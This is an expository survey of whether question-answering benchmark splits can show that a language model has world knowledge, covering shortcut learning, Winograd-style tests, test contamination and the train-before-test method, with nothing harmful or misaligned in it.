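# Can a question-answering benchmark's train, dev and test splits show that a system has world knowledge?

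## What do the three splits measure, and what counts as world knowledge?

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed collection of questions with agreed answers that researchers use to score and compare computer systems. Designers of many such benchmarks want to test world knowledge, meaning the unstated facts and everyday regularities needed to answer a question. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018), for example, contains 12,247 multiple-choice questions, written by crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), that often require knowledge from outside the text. Designers usually divide their questions into training, development and test splits. This division comes from statistics, where it solves a narrower problem than testing for world knowledge. People commonly treat a high score on the test split as evidence that a system has world knowledge, and sometimes it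 is, but that conclusion needs a separate argument.

### What each split is for

Developers use the training split to fit the system, adjusting its numerical parameters until its answers match the given ones. They use the development split (also known as the validation set) to choose the architecture and settings and to decide when to stop training. They use the test split to compute the final score, which should be a good predictor of performance in actual use, according to *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024).

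Choosing between versions of a system on the test split tends to inflate the reported score, because the highest of many scores is partly due to luck. Suppose a developer tries thirty versions on 500 questions, and each version would get 80% right in the long run. If their errors were independent, the top scorer would get about 83 or 84% by luck alone, and reporting that figure would overstate the system's accuracy by three or four points.

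Tuning on the test split seems to do less damage in practice than the textbooks suggest. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three language tasks. In each run they picked the best of thirty configurations twice, once by development score and once by test score. Picking by test score inflated the result significantly on every benchmark. On the two image benchmarks, though, both methods gave the same configuration in over 40% of runs, and in most comparisons the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The ranking of the models barely changed. This is reassuring, because researchers often break the rule against choosing a model on the same split used to report its score. The test answers of *GLUE* (2018), a collection of language-understanding tasks, are not public,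 so the developers of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, chose their best version on the development split and reported its score on that split. Researchers try far more than thirty configurations over the years they work on a popular benchmark, but Fregonara and colleagues also review replications with newly collected images, which support the same conclusion.

When the three-way split became standard, systems learned everything from the training split. A language model now first goes through pretraining, a long general training on very large text collections, before it is trained or tested on a benchmark. Later training on examples of a particular task, such as a benchmark's training split, is called fine-tuning. Most of what such a model has stored therefore comes from outside the benchmark, and the three splits give no control over it.

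### What a test score estimates

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell out what a score measures when all goes well. For a model f and n test items, each a question xᵢ with its right answer yᵢ, the observed error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that accuracy is one minus the error. What researchers want to know is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over all the items that the same source could ever produce. The observed error is a sound estimate of the expected error on three conditions: the test items are independent of the model (nobody trained it on them), they are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them.

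The number of questions a split needs can be calculated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an unseen, infinite population of questions. For right-or-wrong scoring, the standard error is then √(s(1−s)/n), where s is the observed accuracy and n is the number of questions. A system that gets 80% of 1,000 questions right has a standard error of about 1.3 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 77.5% to 82.5%. Questions that come in groups, such as several about one passage, carry less information than the same number of separate ones. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by ignoring the groups. Miller calls what underlies the score a "skill", but the statistics estimate only the average score on more questions of the same kind, however the system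 achieves it.

The condition about a single distribution matters most for this question. A question-answering benchmark's distribution is the process that produced its questions, including the particular crowdworkers, instructions, list of topics and method of making up wrong options. Designers commonly draw all three splits from the same distribution by shuffling the finished questions and dividing them at random. A test score of 80% then estimates accuracy on more questions produced the same way. It does not estimate the share of everyday facts that a system knows, and it may not carry over even to a similar benchmark. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, the ranking of image recognition models carries over to other datasets surprisingly well, but their accuracy figures do not.

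Inferring that a system knows about the world from its accuracy on more questions like these requires extra assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this step as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, implies the inference I. Psychologists study such assumptions under the name construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is supposed to measure. For world knowledge, the critical assumption is that a system without the knowledge could not do well on the questions, and splitting the questions at random does nothing to ensure this.

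### The same score by different rules

The formulas don't take into account how a system arrived at its answers. Suppose the question writers tended to make the right option the longest (an annotation artifact). A system can learn this pattern from the training split and use it to score higher on the test split, which has the same pattern.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a toy example in which a small neural network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but drops to random guessing when the shapes appear in other places, because it learned position instead of shape. At least three rules fit the original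 pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller. As long as the test pictures are made the same way as the training pictures, nobody can tell from the score which rule the network follows.

Geirhos and colleagues classify the rules a system might follow by how widely they work. Some rules fit the training data but fail on new data from the same source, which is overfitting. Others pass this same-source test (i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed") but fail when the data come from a systematically different source (o.o.d., "out of distribution"). Geirhos and colleagues call these rules shortcuts. The remaining rules pass both tests. For a benchmark, a shortcut can be defined more directly as a pattern that predicts the right answers without the ability that the designers want to test. The two definitions mostly pick out the same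 patterns, but they can disagree. If the writers of every available benchmark favoured long right answers, a system that relied on length would also pass the different-source tests, so length would be a shortcut only under the second definition.

Models that score almost the same on held-out items from the same source as their training data can still behave very differently on other items. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the small classifier on top. On held-out items from the same source, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8%. They were also tested on items designed to catch models that assume a sentence follows from any other that contains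 all its words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs of this type, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66%, where guessing gives 50%. The models are old and the task is not question answering, but the design is unusually clean because the data, the architecture and the same-source score were all nearly constant across the copies.

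Geirhos and colleagues conclude that different-source tests should become standard. They also adapt Morgan's Canon, a maxim from animal psychology, to argue that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning adequately explains the result. Both proposals seem right, but they have limits. A system can fail a different-source test because the new questions need facts that the old ones did not, rather than because it learned a shortcut. And since they want a good out-of-distribution test to be one that most current models struggle with, failure rates on such tests are a poor guide to how common shortcuts are. The maxim puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model has the high-level ability, but whether a given model took a shortcut is still an empirical question.

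### Four ways to reach a right answer

A benchmark might include this question: "Nadia filled a glass bottle to the brim with water, screwed on the cap and left it in the freezer overnight. What did she probably find in the morning?" The options are (a) the bottle was empty, (b) the bottle had cracked from the pressure inside, (c) the bottle was warm, and (d) nothing had changed. A system can choose (b) in at least four ways.

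1. It remembers the question. It has met this item, or a near-copy about Tom and a jam jar, together with the answer. The copy may have been in the benchmark's own training split (overlap) or elsewhere in the text that the model trained on (contamination).
2. It follows a cue in the wording. Option (b) is the longest and the only one that mentions a cause. If the writers took more trouble over right answers than over wrong ones, a system could choose (b) without reading about Nadia at all.
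3. It has stored the fact. Somewhere in pretraining it picked up that full glass bottles break in the freezer, and it applies this to Nadia's.
4. It infers the answer from other stored facts: a freezer turns water to ice, water expands as it freezes, glass does not stretch. It may never have met a text about a bottle in a freezer.

Each of these earns the same point, but only the stored fact and the inference draw on world knowledge. The border between a remembered question and a stored fact is not sharp, since anyone who has memorised the item about Tom's jar has in some sense learned that jars crack. The difference is that someone who has the fact can also use it elsewhere, for example to explain the broken glass in the freezer or to decide how far to fill the next bottle. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) gives a general form of this requirement, taken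 from the computational linguist David Schlangen. For a task to be a useful test of a capability, researchers have to show that success on it relies on abilities that they can define independently of the task and that transfer to other tasks.

Changing the question can distinguish some of the routes to an answer. If the bottle contains vodka, which stays liquid in a household freezer, the right answer becomes (d). A remembered answer or a preference for long options still leads to (b), and the stored warning about glass bottles may well do so too. Inference leads to (d), provided that the system also knows that vodka stays liquid there.

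*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built out of such pairs. It starts from a question that spread online in February 2026: the car wash is 50 metres away, so should I walk or drive? Most models answered "walk", though the car has to be there. As the paper points out, "drive" would not have proved much either. A model may give that answer because it takes the car into account, or because driving is its cautious default for such questions, and only a changed version (walking over to buy a gift card, say) tells the two apart. The benchmark has 100 scenarios, each in one version where an unstated constraint applies and another where a minimal edit removes it. Claude Opus 4.6 respected the constraint practically every time it applied, the best result of the ten models. But it also acted as if the constraint applied in 18% of trials where it did not, against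 10% for human raters, and it came fourth on the paired score. All ten models did better on the constraint items alone than on the pairs. None of them had a training split for this benchmark, so they must have had their cautious bias already.

A model may also reach an answer by more than one route at once. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, as it named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an intermediate step that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the model's representation of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is good evidence of a real two-step inference. They also found a shortcut to the same answer running alongside this inference. Their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter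 of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successes, so the case shows that a model can combine inference with a shortcut, but not how often this happens.

### World knowledge, and where a system gets it

Papers define world knowledge differently. *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021) defines it as what people learn and generalise from physical and social experience, and treats commonsense knowledge as the part that most people share. *GLUE* makes the two separate categories. Its "world knowledge" covers what can be clearly expressed as facts, along with less common geographical, legal or technical knowledge (hikes around Mount Fuji are hikes in Japan). Its "common sense" covers what is harder to express as facts and what most people know whatever their education. The first, broader definition suits the freezer question better, because a reader could answer it from textbook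 physics (water expands as it freezes) or from kitchen experience (bottles crack in the freezer).

In *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, Do, Li and colleagues (2024) merged existing definitions of commonsense knowledge into one and used it to label questions from Talmor and colleagues' benchmark and its successor. A large portion of the questions did not concern commonsense knowledge, and language models did markedly worse on those that did. An overall score on these benchmarks therefore overstates how well a model answers the commonsense questions, even if it uses no shortcuts.

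A system can get the world knowledge it uses in three ways. It may have learned it in pretraining, before it was trained or tested on the benchmark. It may have learned it from the training split, since a system can learn something about kitchens from a few hundred questions about them. The test score then partly reflects knowledge gained from the benchmark. Or the system may look the fact up while answering, with a search engine or a store of documents, so that the score depends on how well it searches and reads.

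Testers can rule out two of these sources through the test setup. In closed-book testing, the system answers without looking anything up. In zero-shot testing, it gets no training examples of the task, so the training split cannot have supplied the answer. Under both restrictions, any knowledge the system shows must come from pretraining, its earlier general training. The restrictions do not rule out a remembered question or a cue in the wording, because a model can also pick up both in pretraining.

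## Why should the knowledge come from outside the training split?

Zero-shot testing does not use the training split, so a system may fail because the question format is unfamiliar, even if it has the relevant knowledge. Many designers therefore keep a training split but try to limit what systems can learn from it. Systems should learn the task from this split, meaning what the questions look like and what counts as an answer, and get the facts from elsewhere.

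### The argument

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, make the case for this most directly. They are concerned with commonsense questions, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. There are far too many everyday facts (steel is hard, planets are big) for any training split to cover.
2. If a system learns some of these facts from the training split and then answers test questions that need the same ones, its score shows only that it learned those.
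3. A system that can handle everyday questions in general must therefore get most of its knowledge from other sources, such as large text collections.
4. So the training split should teach the format, and the test should need knowledge from elsewhere.

Elazar and colleagues give the example of the test sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of steel". To work out that "it" is the ball, a reader has to know that steel is strong. A training question from another benchmark mentions a steel property and a wooden one, and leaves a blank for whichever is harder. A system could learn from this question that steel is hard, and then correctly choose the ball. Elazar and colleagues doubt that the system would also learn anything about styrofoam, which replaces steel in the companion sentence, where "it" is the table.

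Researchers want to treat a few hundred test questions as a sample of everyday facts, but the sample misleads them if the training split taught those facts in particular. A system that learns from a training question that steel is hard does know that fact, but a score on facts it was taught this way doesn't show whether it knows others. In the same way, if a teacher covers only the part of the syllabus that will be on the exam, the pupils' marks don't show how well they know the rest.

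The claim that there are too many everyday facts to cover is surely true in general, but it is less clearly true of the facts that one benchmark needs. Crowdworkers who write questions to the same instructions tend to think of similar things, so tens of thousands of training questions might cover a good share of what a thousand test questions require. The argument gives designers a goal, but they need experiments to find out whether a particular training split supplied the knowledge.

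### Two tests without training questions

The easiest way to stop a training split from teaching facts is to leave it out. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed a test with no training split as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words and contain a pronoun that refers to something different in each. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy. With "small" in place of "big", "it" is the suitcase.

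The flip is meant to stop a program from finding the answer by counting which words occur together. Trophies and suitcases can both be big or small, so those counts should not favor either one. Levesque and colleagues called such questions "Google-proof" and gave an example of a question that isn't: "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant (or carcinogenic)." Only the women can be pregnant and only the pills can be carcinogenic, so a program could match the words and ignore the rest of the sentence. Levesque and colleagues also said the term applied only if nobody had yet posted the answers on the web.

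Levesque and colleagues did not intend to provide any training annotations, but their stated reason was different from the argument above: they wanted to stay neutral between methods. They expected the winning system to store everyday knowledge explicitly and reason with it, but were content for statistical methods to win if those worked better. They did plan to help competitors prepare, by publishing in advance a list of the 500 or so words that would appear in a 50-question test. Competitors would then know which parts of the world to learn about without seeing the questions.

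The Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), from the same period, is closer to the argument. Each question gives a short premise and two possible causes or effects. For example, if a man lost his balance on a ladder, did he fall off it or climb up it? *SemEval-2012 Task 7* (Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele, 2012) describes a competition built on COPA's 1,000 questions. The designers had randomly assigned 500 to development and 500 to testing, with no training split. Competitors could use any text collection or knowledge database they liked, and the organisers hoped this would force them to look for a good source of knowledge instead of tuning a learning algorithm.

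The results suggest that the source of knowledge mattered. Several systems used much the same method. They measured how much more often words from the premise and from each option occurred near each other than chance would predict, and chose the option with the stronger link. With 16 gigabytes of books from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, this method got 58.8% of the test questions right. With only 1.9 gigabytes of personal stories from blogs, which include everyday events such as falling off a ladder, and a wider window for "near", it got 65.2%. One team added further features and a trained classifier to its word statistics and gained 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

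All these scores were much closer to guessing (50%) than to human accuracy (99%). Gordon and colleagues began to doubt whether large text collections held the necessary information in a form that systems could easily access, and thought that automated reasoning might be needed. Systems did no better when the Winograd challenge became a competition in 2016. According to the organisers' page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the top score was 58%, so nobody won a prize and there was no second round.

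Two years later, Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, got better results by replacing the pronoun with each candidate in turn and using language models to calculate which of the two sentences was more probable. Nobody had trained these models on pronoun questions. Fourteen of them combined got 63.7% of the original 273 Winograd questions right, compared with 52.8% for the best earlier system. Part of the gain came from a text collection that Trinh and Le built by selecting web pages that shared words with the test questions. They didn't use the answers, but they did choose some of the training text to match the test. Even without that collection, ten models combined reached 61.5%, so some of the knowledge could come from ordinary text.

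### What happened when a large training split arrived

By 2019 language models were scoring over 90% on the original challenge, and many researchers suspected shortcuts. WinoGrande was designed in response, as a much larger benchmark in the same style, with a blank in place of the pronoun. Crowdworkers wrote the questions, and the designers filtered out those that simple classifiers could easily answer. WinoGrande has 40,938 training questions, 1,267 for development and 1,767 for testing, and models that trained on the training questions came close to human scores. Elazar and colleagues object to this use of a large training split. They offer three explanations for the apparent progress: lenient scoring, leftover annotation artifacts, and knowledge that models picked up from the training split.

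To make the scoring stricter, they give a point only when a model gets both twin sentences right. In general, the score of a group of closely related items is the lowest score of any item in it:

group score = min over j of f(xⱼ)

where f is the score on a single item xⱼ. For twins with two options each, chance falls from 50% to 25%, assuming that the guesses are independent. A system that always picks the first candidate gets 50% on single sentences and nothing at all on pairs.

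One test for artifacts removes text that a person would need to answer the question. One version removes both candidate answers, leaving something like "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The other keeps only the part of the sentence with the pronoun, such as "because it is too large". A model that still beats chance on many such fragments must be relying on something other than the intended reasoning.

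The third experiment was zero-shot and used a different format, because the models' word-filling method makes it hard to compare candidates of different lengths fairly. The right candidate replaces the pronoun, and the word that differs between the twins is blanked out. The model has to decide whether "the trophy is too ..." should end in "large" or "small". This only works for some sentences, so there are fewer items. The table gives the percentages of right answers.

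| | Original challenge, single | Original challenge, pairs | WinoGrande, single | WinoGrande, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| RoBERTa-large after training on WinoGrande, full text | 89.7 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 58.5 |
| Same model, both candidates removed | 60.7 | 40.4 | 53.1 | 31.1 |
| Same model, only the part with the pronoun | 64.9 | 33.9 | 53.1 | 22.3 |
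| RoBERTa-large, zero-shot, changed format | 73.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 12.5 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, zero-shot, changed format | 78.8 | 57.6 | 58.7 | 20.8 |

Scoring in pairs lowers the fine-tuned model's score by about 10 points on the original challenge and 13 on WinoGrande. The WinoGrande figures come from the development set, because the test answers are not public, and cover only questions that have a twin. The model scored 78.3% on all the development questions, so those without a twin seem to be easier, perhaps because they contain more artifacts.

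The fragments show that the original challenge was less Google-proof than intended. The model still got 40% of pairs right with both candidates missing, and 34% after leaving out the 37 of 273 questions that earlier researchers had marked as solvable by word association. The model may also have memorized some questions. It solved the trophy pair from either kind of fragment, although nothing in "because it is too large" points to a trophy. Elazar and colleagues found the full sentence on several websites, two of them in a web collection that was probably part of RoBERTa's pretraining data. WinoGrande held up much better on this check, with one of the model's scores 6 points above chance and the other slightly below it.

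How well a model scores on the fragments also depends on how it was trained. When Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa with a different method, which reuses the part of the model that fills in missing words, its pair score without candidates fell to 30% on the original challenge and 18% on WinoGrande. With the full text, its scores hardly changed on the original challenge and fell by about four points on WinoGrande pairs. A model can therefore do well on these questions while relying less on the cues in them.

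Finally, Elazar and colleagues trained three models on growing portions of WinoGrande's training split and tested them on questions held back from it. BERT got 9% of pairs right before this training, 22% after 2,000 examples and 39% after 16,000. ALBERT, a relative of BERT, rose from 17.2% to 32.4% after 500 examples and 53.3% after 2,000, but reached 64.2% only after 14,000 more. They conclude that the models got practically no commonsense ability from pretraining, that they learned much of what they have in fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning is a very inefficient way to learn it.

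### Did the knowledge come from the training split?

The zero-shot results on WinoGrande are the main evidence that pretraining gave the models no world knowledge, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. All six models that Elazar and colleagues tested scored below 25% on pairs, which the researchers describe as random. However, 25% is the chance level only if a model guesses independently on each twin. In the changed format, a model that simply prefers the word "large" will fill both blanks with it, get exactly one twin right, and score zero on the pair.

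A fairer check compares how often a model gets both twins right with how often it gets both wrong. A model with no relevant information should do each equally often, however strongly it prefers certain words. If s is the single score and g the pair score, the share of pairs with both wrong is 1 − 2s + g. For ALBERT-xxlarge on WinoGrande, this is about 3.5%, against 20.8% with both right. The other five models also got both right more often than both wrong, from 11.1% against 4.9% for the smaller BERT to 12.5% against 1.4% for the larger one. So the models had learned something relevant in pretraining, though a strong preference for one word usually outweighed it. Some of what they learned may be word association rather than knowledge.

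ALBERT-xxlarge did much better on the original challenge, getting 57.6% of pairs right. Elazar and colleagues discount this result because the challenge contains so many artifacts. Their worry is reasonable, but the model still got 54.8% of pairs right after they left out the questions that people had marked as solvable by association. RoBERTa got only 25 to 34% on fragments of those same questions, so cues that survive in fragments probably don't explain ALBERT's whole score, though the comparison is rough because the model and the format both differ. Memory of the questions is harder to exclude, but either way it isn't fair to describe ALBERT's performance as random.

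Training on five hundred questions nearly doubled ALBERT's pair score, although so few questions cannot contain many of the facts that the test questions need. Elazar and colleagues offer another reading, in which common sense consists of knowledge and reasoning. The model may already have had some of the knowledge, and training may have taught it how to reason with it. They leave the question open and ask for careful splits that could settle it. They also suggest that WinoGrande's sentences are rather unnatural (the one about the steel property is an example) and that part of the effect of training may be to get a model used to them.

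Their appendix contains some evidence that training released knowledge the models already had. They repeated the experiment with the training method that reuses the word-filling part of the model. After 1,000 examples, RoBERTa got 36% of pairs right with this method and 16% with the standard one. Both methods used the same amount of training data, so the facts in it can hardly explain the 20-point difference. ALBERT showed the opposite pattern at 2,000 examples, getting 35% with the word-filling method and 53% with the standard one. Neither method is always better, but how well training connects a model's existing abilities to the task clearly matters a lot.

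The single scores fit this reading less well. ALBERT's single score rose from 55.6% to only 60.1% over the first 500 examples, then to 62.9% after 2,000 and 76.8% by 16,000. Most of the improvement came late, when the model had presumably long since learned the format. The early jump in pair scores may largely reflect the model learning to respond to the word that differs between the twins. The later, slower gains could come from new facts, better reasoning or artifacts, and the learning curves don't show which.

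There is also some tension between the argument's premise, that a training split is too small to teach everyday facts, and its conclusion, that models learned most of their common sense there. Both can be true only if WinoGrande requires such a narrow range of facts that 16,000 examples can cover many of them. A high score would then be poor evidence of general knowledge, which supports the argument. But if the facts came from pretraining, the training split did roughly what Elazar and colleagues think it should do.

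Later models have made the second possibility much more credible. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) collects published WinoGrande scores. Meta's Llama 2 models, from 2023, range from 69.2% for the smallest to 80.2% for the largest. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of the same year, reached 87.5% with a few examples in its prompt. The best model in the original WinoGrande paper scored 79.1% after fine-tuning on the training split, and people score 94%. A few examples can show a model the format but can't teach it thousands of facts, so whatever GPT-4 used to answer the questions came almost entirely from its earlier training. That training might have included some of WinoGrande's published training questions.

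Gevers and colleagues also tested how robust such scores are by rewording the development questions so that the blank came at the end. Every model did worse. The largest Llama 2 fell from 78% to 70%, and Google's largest Gemma 2 fell from 66% to 56%. If the models had fully understood the sentences, the rewording should have made little difference. However, the scoring method also changed, which may explain some of the drop. For the original questions, the researchers added up the probabilities of the words after the blank, and for the reworded ones, they added up those of the candidate itself.

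WinoGrande has little room left to separate good models. The gap between GPT-4's score and the human score was already small, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025) translated the test split into Estonian by hand for *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* and found that 89 of its 1,767 English questions (5%) were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct, so a perfect score would be slightly suspicious.

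The original challenge has a more serious problem, because its proviso about the web no longer holds. Gevers and colleagues cite a count that found 58% of its questions in RedPajama, a public pretraining collection, and about 30% in another. COPA's designers took a similar risk by publishing the test questions together with the development ones. In *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, Gordon asks competitors to behave ethically and warns that cheating can ruin a career, but such warnings can't stop a program that collects web pages from copying the questions. COPA was nonetheless used again from 2019 as part of SuperGLUE, a collection of harder language-understanding tasks. In *From Test-Taking to Test-Making*, Roemmele and Gordon (2024), two of COPA's creators, took it for granted that language models excel at commonsense questions and studied how well the models write COPA questions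 instead.

### Supplying the knowledge with the question

Researchers can give a model the facts and test how it uses them, instead of trying to infer where it got them. *CIKQA* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2023), whose team includes all four *Back to Square One* researchers, builds a benchmark on this idea. It takes 14,599 questions from four sources: pronoun questions (including Winograd and WinoGrande ones), Talmor and colleagues' *CommonsenseQA*, COPA, and ATOMIC, a database of everyday causes and effects. It puts every question in the same two-option format.

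A program then searched three databases of everyday knowledge for facts that link the question to its possible answers. For "The fish ate the worm. It was hungry", a useful fact would connect being hungry with eating. Five crowdworkers judged whether the facts found for each question were accurate and sufficient to answer it, and Zhang and colleagues accepted the facts only if at least four said they were. The facts met this standard for 3,007 questions, or about 21%.

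The best system turned the facts into a sentence and gave it to a small version of BERT along with the question. After training, BERT alone got 70.1% of all questions right. With the automatically retrieved facts, good and bad, it got 74.3%. When Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the system only on questions with sufficient facts, accuracy was about 85.5%, which they report as a gain of 15.3 points over BERT alone.

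That figure needs careful reading because the baseline covers all questions, while the higher score covers only the 21% with sufficient knowledge. Questions for which a database holds the right fact may well be easier. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2022) note alongside the full results in the *CIKQA* preprint that the two settings are not directly comparable. The 4.2-point difference is a cleaner comparison because both scores are for the same questions, but most of the facts supplied for those questions were insufficient.

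The learning curve is more informative. When every question came with sufficient facts, the system got 61% right after five training questions and 81% after ten. Thousands more questions added less than five points. This is what we would expect if the system had only the format left to learn from the training split. BERT without the facts improved much more slowly on the full set, from 56% after ten questions to 64% after 500 and 70% after 5,000.

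Zhang and colleagues also trained the system on one source and tested it on another, which all but rules out learning the necessary facts in training. After training on the *CommonsenseQA* questions with sufficient knowledge, of which there were only 59, it got 91% of the ATOMIC questions right with the facts, while BERT got 60% without them. Here both figures are for questions with sufficient knowledge, so they are better evidence that supplying the facts helps than the 15.3-point difference is. The reasoning is fairly easy, though. Zhang and colleagues note that for most of these tasks a model mainly has to find the relevant link between question and answer. A system that favours whichever option resembles the supplied sentence could do well without much understanding.

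It is harder to judge whether the facts are sufficient. Zhang and colleagues trained the same system to tell sufficient from insufficient knowledge, using equal numbers of each. After thousands of examples, it was right only 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This matters for reading scores because a model that cannot tell when it lacks the necessary fact will still choose an option, and with two options it will be right half the time. The system was a small model from 2018, so this result does not show what current models can do.

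The pronoun questions were the exception throughout. The system scored between 50 and 55% on them after training on any of the other three sources, even with facts that people had judged sufficient. To answer the question about the fish and the worm, the system must know that hungry animals eat, then put each animal in place of "it" and check which version fits that fact. Training on the other kinds of question had given it no practice at making and comparing these substitutions.

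## How can a system learn the task without learning the answers?

Leaving out the training split can make a model look ignorant when it only lacks practice with the format. A model may also do well because its earlier training included thousands of similar questions, which means the test is not really zero-shot. In both cases, the score depends partly on task familiarity, meaning practice with a benchmark's format and style of question. To separate practice from ability, some researchers now give every model the same practice before the test.

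### How practice distorts zero-shot scores

A model can often recall a fact in one format but not in another. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracks when a language model becomes competent at six question formats during pretraining. The model could complete a sentence or fill in a blank after 70,000 training steps, answer an open question after 85,000 and choose among options after 99,000. It could not judge whether a statement was true until the third stage of pretraining, long after step 868,000. A tester who used only true-or-false questions at step 100,000 would have seen little sign of facts the model could already recall in other formats.

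A model that was competent at a format still could not use it to retrieve every fact it knew. The researchers took facts that the model could already retrieve in one format and checked whether it could retrieve them in the others by the step they expected. It could do so for 72% of the evaluated facts in multiple choice, but only 32% in sentence completion. A low score in a single format is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the facts.

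Task contamination means that a model's earlier training included examples of the same task, even if none came from the test split. Li and Flanigan (2024) looked for it in *Task Contamination* by testing 12 models on 16 classification datasets, including COPA, against a baseline that always gives the most common answer. The dataset was older than the model's training data in 136 of the 192 model-dataset pairs and newer in the other 56. Models beat the baseline significantly more often on the older datasets, and rarely beat it by a significant margin on the newer ones. The newer datasets were no harder for fine-tuned models, so difficulty does not explain the gap.

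Release dates cannot show what a model trained on, so Li and Flanigan also searched the small fine-tuning sets of Alpaca and Vicuna, two models built on Meta's LLaMA. Vicuna's set contained 33 examples of RTE, a task of judging whether one text follows from another, and Vicuna scored 10.6 points higher on it than LLaMA did. However, Alpaca gained 24.2 points on a dataset for which the search found no examples, so general training in following instructions can apparently help just as much. The dates are decent evidence that earlier exposure raises scores, but they don't show whether the gain comes from practice at the task or memory of the test questions.

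### The same practice for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, treat practising for a benchmark's task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Some developers add question-and-answer data to pretraining. Others choose their pretraining text by its effect on benchmark scores, which is harder to notice. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a deliberate version, in which a fast classifier ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and the developers keep the top tenth of the text. A model trained on this text has in effect practised for the benchmark, even if the text contains none of the benchmark's questions.

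Outsiders cannot remove or reliably measure the practice a model has already had on a task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore propose fine-tuning every model on the same, sufficiently large set of task examples before comparing them. This method later became known as train-before-test.

They tried it on 56 base models (models that have had pretraining but no later fine-tuning), with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports from around then start to mention practices of this kind. The main benchmarks were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To compare newer and older models fairly, they fitted the equation

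A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, c is the point below which models only guess, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the gap between newer and older models after allowing for computation.

The practice material for MMLU was about 100,000 questions from the training splits of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K it was about 600,000 mathematics examples. The table gives the gap in percentage points and marks statistically significant gaps with an asterisk.

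| Benchmark and format | Gap before equal training | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, lettered options | 7.3* | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1* | 0.5 |
| ARC (school science), lettered options | 12.0* | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations), lettered options | 11.4* | 0.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, ten options | 3.6* | 2.4* |
| MMLU-Pro, cut to four options | 4.9* | 1.6 |

Equal training closed the gap mainly by raising the scores of older models, some of which had scored at chance and gained more than ten points. The newer models gained little, as expected if they had already had such training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created a similar gap deliberately by fine-tuning copies of older models on the task data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Further training for both groups cut the difference to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

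The experiment most relevant to world knowledge changed the format but kept the same questions. In the usual MMLU format, the model is given all four options and picks a letter. In "cloze" scoring, it is given only the question, and the tester checks which answer text the model assigns the highest probability. Scored this way, newer and older models differed by less than a point on MMLU, and by at most 1.2 points on ARC and HellaSwag. The newer models' lead on MMLU therefore came largely from being better at multiple choice, and they did not necessarily have more world knowledge. Memorisation of test questions also seems unlikely to explain a lead that appears on ARC and HellaSwag only when the options have letters.

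This finding applies to models with equal computation. It doesn't mean that language models stopped gaining knowledge in late 2023, because developers have also used more computation over time, and models with more of it scored higher in both formats. Cloze scoring has its own distortions, since an answer can be improbable just because it is oddly worded.

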